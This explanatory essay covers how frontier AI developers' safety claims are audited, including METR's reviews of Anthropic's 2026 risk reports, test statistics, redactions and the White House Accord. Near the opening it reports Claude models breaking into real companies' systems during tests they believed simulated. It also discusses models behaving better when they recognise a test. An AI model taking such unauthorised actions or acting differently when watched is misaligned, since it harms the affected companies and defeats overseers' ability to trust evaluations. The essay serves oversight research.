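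Even when something goes wrong, people disagree about what it means. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that the models had been told were simulations. According to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, as summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that a misconfiguration explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. Anthropic later walked the letter back and judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that it departed from what the developer intended.

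Some of a developer's duties are much easier to check. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. An ordinary auditor with access to the company's records could have checked whether the filters were working as described.

### What a clean test can show

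Suppose a developer gives a model 3,000 tasks and it does nothing dangerous. If the model failed once in 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/n at that confidence level.

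The last column of this table shows how many failures a day would still be consistent with the test results if customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

These are upper limits, not estimates, and the true rate could be zero. But a limit of 1 in 1,000 is not very reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic.

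The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. If the 3,000 tasks are 30 scenarios with 100 versions each, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the developer effectively has 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 1% of customers' tasks run unattended for days, and the developer tested none of them. The model could fail at all of these tasks without affecting the test results, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%, eleven times the original limit. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better during it, the results may not apply to real use at all. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

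A developer can avoid much of this problem by arguing that a model can't cause the harm. If a model can't complete the easier steps of a plan, nobody has to run it three million times to show that it won't carry out the whole plan. This argument depends on having tests that the model fails. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning that models do too well on them for the tests to measure the limits of their abilities.

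### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its 186-page risk report covering February to July. In one section, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic supported the rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere and had gone unnoticed. It expected its safeguards to stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Its evidence included experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the models themselves. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is no substitute for an outside review.

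METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all its conclusions.

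METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

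The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is perhaps the most serious criticism, because a method that would give a "low" result whatever the real risk provides no information. The clean audit reports for the polluting plants in Gujarat were uninformative for the same reason.

### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR had reached a similarly divided verdict in May. Anthropic had argued in its February report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

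METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly chosen employees all answered "no", up to 18% of the staff could disagree, by the same calculation used for the 3,000 tasks. More importantly, employees can be wrong about what a model can do. METR added that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so contribute to the danger, well before it fully automated that research.

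METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

There is no contradiction in this. An accountant who has seen a company's bank balance can believe that it is solvent and still refuse to approve accounts that fail to show it. But a reviewer's reasons matter a great deal for what happens next. In this invented example, a developer and a reviewer agree that the risk from a model is 0.1%, for different reasons:

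| | Developer | Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that a capable model would try | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that safeguards would fail to stop it | 20% | 50% |
| Risk from this model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk from a later model that is certainly capable | 0.2% | 10% |

Releasing the later model would add little danger if the developer is right, but if the reviewer is right, that model will be 100 times as dangerous as the current one unless training or safeguards improve first. A press release stating that an independent reviewer "agreed that risk was low" would be true but would omit the reviewer's more worrying assessment of the later model.

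Real assessments are less tidy than these columns. Anthropic also relied partly on limits to what its models could do, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not propose these numbers. But METR's reasoning in October was closer to the right-hand column, so its agreement should expire as models become more capable.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

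### More access, less published evidence

The November review was part of a much deeper investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

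Anthropic said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who publish what they can, along with their reasoned conclusions.

The two METR investigations show what the public gained and lost:

| | October: misalignment | November: AI speeding up AI research |
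| --- | --- | --- |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| What Anthropic could do before publication | Redact or veto | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the November redactions as aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. Platform auditors in Europe are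 not required to tell readers as much.

The public can't check METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers would need to see the evidence to work out which tests predict real danger. Anthropic's reply is partly persuasive, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. A second evaluator could examine the same confidential evidence without knowing METR's conclusions. The public still wouldn't see the evidence, but would learn whether two competent groups interpreted it the same way.

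In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally count as conflicted. Paying evaluators from a central pool, one of the reforms in Gujarat, would not remove this kind of conflict.

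METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of independence. Yet in May, October and November, it accepted the company's overall rating of the risk, which is consistent with the risk being low but also with METR being too lenient. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

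Other developers have also allowed outside review, to varying degrees. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

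### Why sending queries is not enough

The argument for deeper access is older than these promises. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues criticised the usual audits of the time, in which outsiders could only send a model inputs and read its outputs (black-box access). With white-box access, an auditor can also examine and modify the model's internal workings. The researchers also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

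Query access was enough for Gender Shades. IBM's program mislabelled about a third of darker-skinned women, so an auditor who tried 20 such photographs would almost certainly have found a mistake. A failure that occurs once in a million tasks is harder to find with queries alone, because the auditor has to guess which input will trigger it. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for such inputs. They can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally display.

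A search of this kind can prove that a failure exists, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the auditor chose inputs that were likely to cause failures. If the search finds nothing, the auditor may have searched badly. White-box access makes an audit more likely to find a fault, but a clean result still doesn't prove that the model is safe. Access to material outside the model may be just as valuable. For instance, an auditor who can see that a developer trained its model on a test will know to ignore the score.

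Developers object to letting outside auditors in mainly because of security. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be worth a great deal to a rival or a hostile government, and each additional person with access could leak them. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work at the company's premises, run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, and sign confidentiality agreements. Amsterdam used a similar method when it ran journalists' tests on welfare records that it could not hand over. These measures address much of the security objection, but they don't settle what auditors may publish, which was the issue in the November redactions.

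Companies can also object to the cost. The evaluators' fees are small compared with what the largest developers spend on computing, but a review also takes up senior engineers' time and could delay a release. Amodei counts delaying Anthropic's model Mythos among the safety measures that cost the company substantially. A small developer would find even the fees a burden, and requiring every developer to pay for months of review could give the largest companies an advantage.

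### Grading the depth of a review

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside auditing of frontier developers. He and his colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which are meant to require more scrutiny of the most capable models and show readers how much scrutiny each developer received. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

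METR did not grade its work on this scale. The October review relied on a single company document and resembles the lowest level at best, while the November assessment looks closer to the second. A reader who knew this would give more weight to METR's agreement in November. Without such a label, a company could use the phrase "independently reviewed by METR" in its publicity for either review.

The levels have the same weakness as the accountants' reasonable and limited assurance, because they describe how thoroughly the auditors looked and not what the auditors found. A developer could truthfully advertise that it had a second-level audit even if the results were bad. A more thorough audit also can't make up for the lack of an agreed limit on risk.

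### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings.

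The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| By | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
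| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls and try to have an independent board committee review its compliance |

The controls are supposed to monitor, among other things, whether models "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after the summer's break-ins.

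The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit against. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may be checking a company against the company's own rules, as certifiers do under ISO/IEC 42001.

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the certification body that certified Anthropic's AI management warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. One could hire a firm to confirm that it has written policies, while the other could give METR months of access to its staff and data. The developer that chose the deeper review would run a greater risk of bad publicity.

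The board committee is supposed to see the findings, but the December commitments don't include publishing them or specify what happens if an auditor reports a serious failure. The board could delay a model, order more tests or decide that the risk is acceptable. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a promise to have "minimum internal standards" is hard to break.

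### Accreditation and licences

Audit firms have offered to fill some of these gaps. Desai calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent checks on the quality of assessments, and accreditation "where appropriate". She discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to the certification body A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors, partly to keep those who work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both firms would probably win business if developers had to use accredited auditors.

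The gaps they point out exist regardless of their interest, but that interest is a reason to look closely at which skills an accreditation scheme would reward. Existing schemes mostly test whether an auditor can examine an organisation's procedures. A firm could excel at that without knowing how to find a hidden ability in a model, while a research group that could find one might fail the accreditation. Desai accepts that neither kind of expertise is enough for every part of an assessment. She welcomes a new scheme that combines SOC 2 reports with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

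Lawmakers are considering going beyond voluntary commitments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz describes the bill as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, and as stronger than that act in some respects and weaker in others. He was not convinced that the bill would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much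 state law.

The case for licensing evaluators is stronger here than for most algorithm audits. If the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the evaluator, so a licence that a regulator can revoke matters more. A licence could also legally require evaluators to report serious dangers to the government, even if the developer objected.

But few organisations can do this work, and many of their staff have worked with, or are friends with, people at the companies. A strict independence rule might leave almost nobody to license, while a loose one would change little. A government could also refuse licences to evaluators whose findings it disliked. Researchers still disagree about methods, so an early licensing exam might mainly test knowledge of methods that later turn out to be poor.

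A legislature could instead guarantee evaluators access, forbid developers from vetoing their conclusions, and let a public body decide disputes over redactions. This would address Gyges's complaint about revocable authority without a detailed definition of a qualified evaluator.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can use this power when a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would still need people who understood the model, and might have to draw them from the same small group of evaluators.
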